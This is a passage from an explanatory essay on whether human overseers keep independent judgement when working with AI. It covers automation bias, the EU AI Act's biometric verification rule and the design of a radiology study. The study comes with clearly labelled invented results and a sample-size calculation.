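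A right to override an AI doesn't guarantee independent judgement. If a year of working with the AI has moved a radiologist's standard towards the AI's, she will see fewer reasons to override it, and her low override rate might look like evidence that the AI is accurate.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen to illustrate the problem. Participants read case files about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and made the decisions themselves. They were free to disregard the score. It did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

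Telling overseers about automation bias probably won't close this gap, because the warnings in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reduced the bias people acquired but did not remove it.

Article 14 comes nearest to requiring independent judgement in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect out of a crowd by face recognition. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. They work independently of each other, but both can see the system's match before they compare the faces, so it could influence both in the same way. A stronger rule would have each person compare the suspect's face with several similar ones without knowing which the system had picked.

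### How to test whether judgement survives

Most evaluations measure whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure what the person carries into later work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that evaluations should examine what kind of user a tool helps to create over time. It cites research on airline pilots in automated cockpits, whose cognitive skills, such as navigating and recalling procedures, deteriorated more than their other skills. A test should therefore cover the thinking that the AI takes over.

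Suppose a group of hospitals wants to know whether radiologists should see the AI's marks at once or only after reading the scan themselves. The hospitals randomly assign radiologists to three groups for a month. One group sees the marks at once, one sees them after reading each scan, and a comparison group reads the same scans without AI. Everyone takes a test without AI before the month starts, the day after it ends, and two months later. Each test has 100 new scans with tumours and 100 with harmless spots, including many of the kind that the AI tends to get wrong.

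These are invented results, with sensitivity (d′) and the decision criterion (c) calculated from the two rates of flagging:

| Group and test | Tumours flagged | Harmless spots flagged | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, both tests | 80% | 20% | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |
| Marks at once, next day | 84% | 32% | 76% | 1.5 | −0.26 |
| Own reading first, next day | 86% | 28% | 79% | 1.7 | −0.25 |
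| Marks at once, two months later | 78% | 24% | 77% | 1.5 | −0.03 |
| Own reading first, two months later | 81% | 21% | 80% | 1.7 | −0.04 |

Radiologists who read each case before seeing the AI's marks kept their ability to tell the cases apart, but they needed less evidence to flag a spot. The next day, they flagged 28% of harmless spots instead of 20%, although their accuracy was almost the same, at 79% compared with 80% without AI. Their criterion had moved about as far as that of the radiologists who saw the marks at once.

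Two months later, both groups have nearly returned to the comparison group's standard, but those who saw the marks at once are still worse at telling tumours from harmless spots. The hospitals might correct a shifted standard sooner by giving feedback on known cases, but people who have lost some of this ability probably need regular practice without the AI.

If radiologists go back to the AI after the first month, the delayed test will measure a mixture of old and new influence. To prevent this, the hospitals would have to keep radiologists from using the AI for two months, which may be hard to justify if it finds tumours they would otherwise miss. A shorter gap would be a reasonable compromise.

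Repeated tests can also reveal changes that a single test would miss. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) measured how well people told true from false information before, during and after AI support over four weeks. Their accuracy on new items after the support ended declined from week to week. Repeated tests also need a comparison group to help rule out boredom or harder items as the cause of a steady decline.

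The hospitals should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter, since this determines how many radiologists they need. With the usual standards for statistical tests, the number per group is roughly

16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

If radiologists' rates of flagging harmless spots vary with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 × (12 / 5)² ≈ 92 radiologists per group. Adjusting for scores on the test given before the month would cut this to about 47 if scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.7. Few hospitals employ that many radiologists, so several would have to take part.

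A hospital that already plans to introduce an AI could get a comparison group cheaply by giving it to some radiologists a few months before others, in random order. It would have to finish the delayed test before the last group gets the AI, because after that there would be no radiologists without it to compare against.
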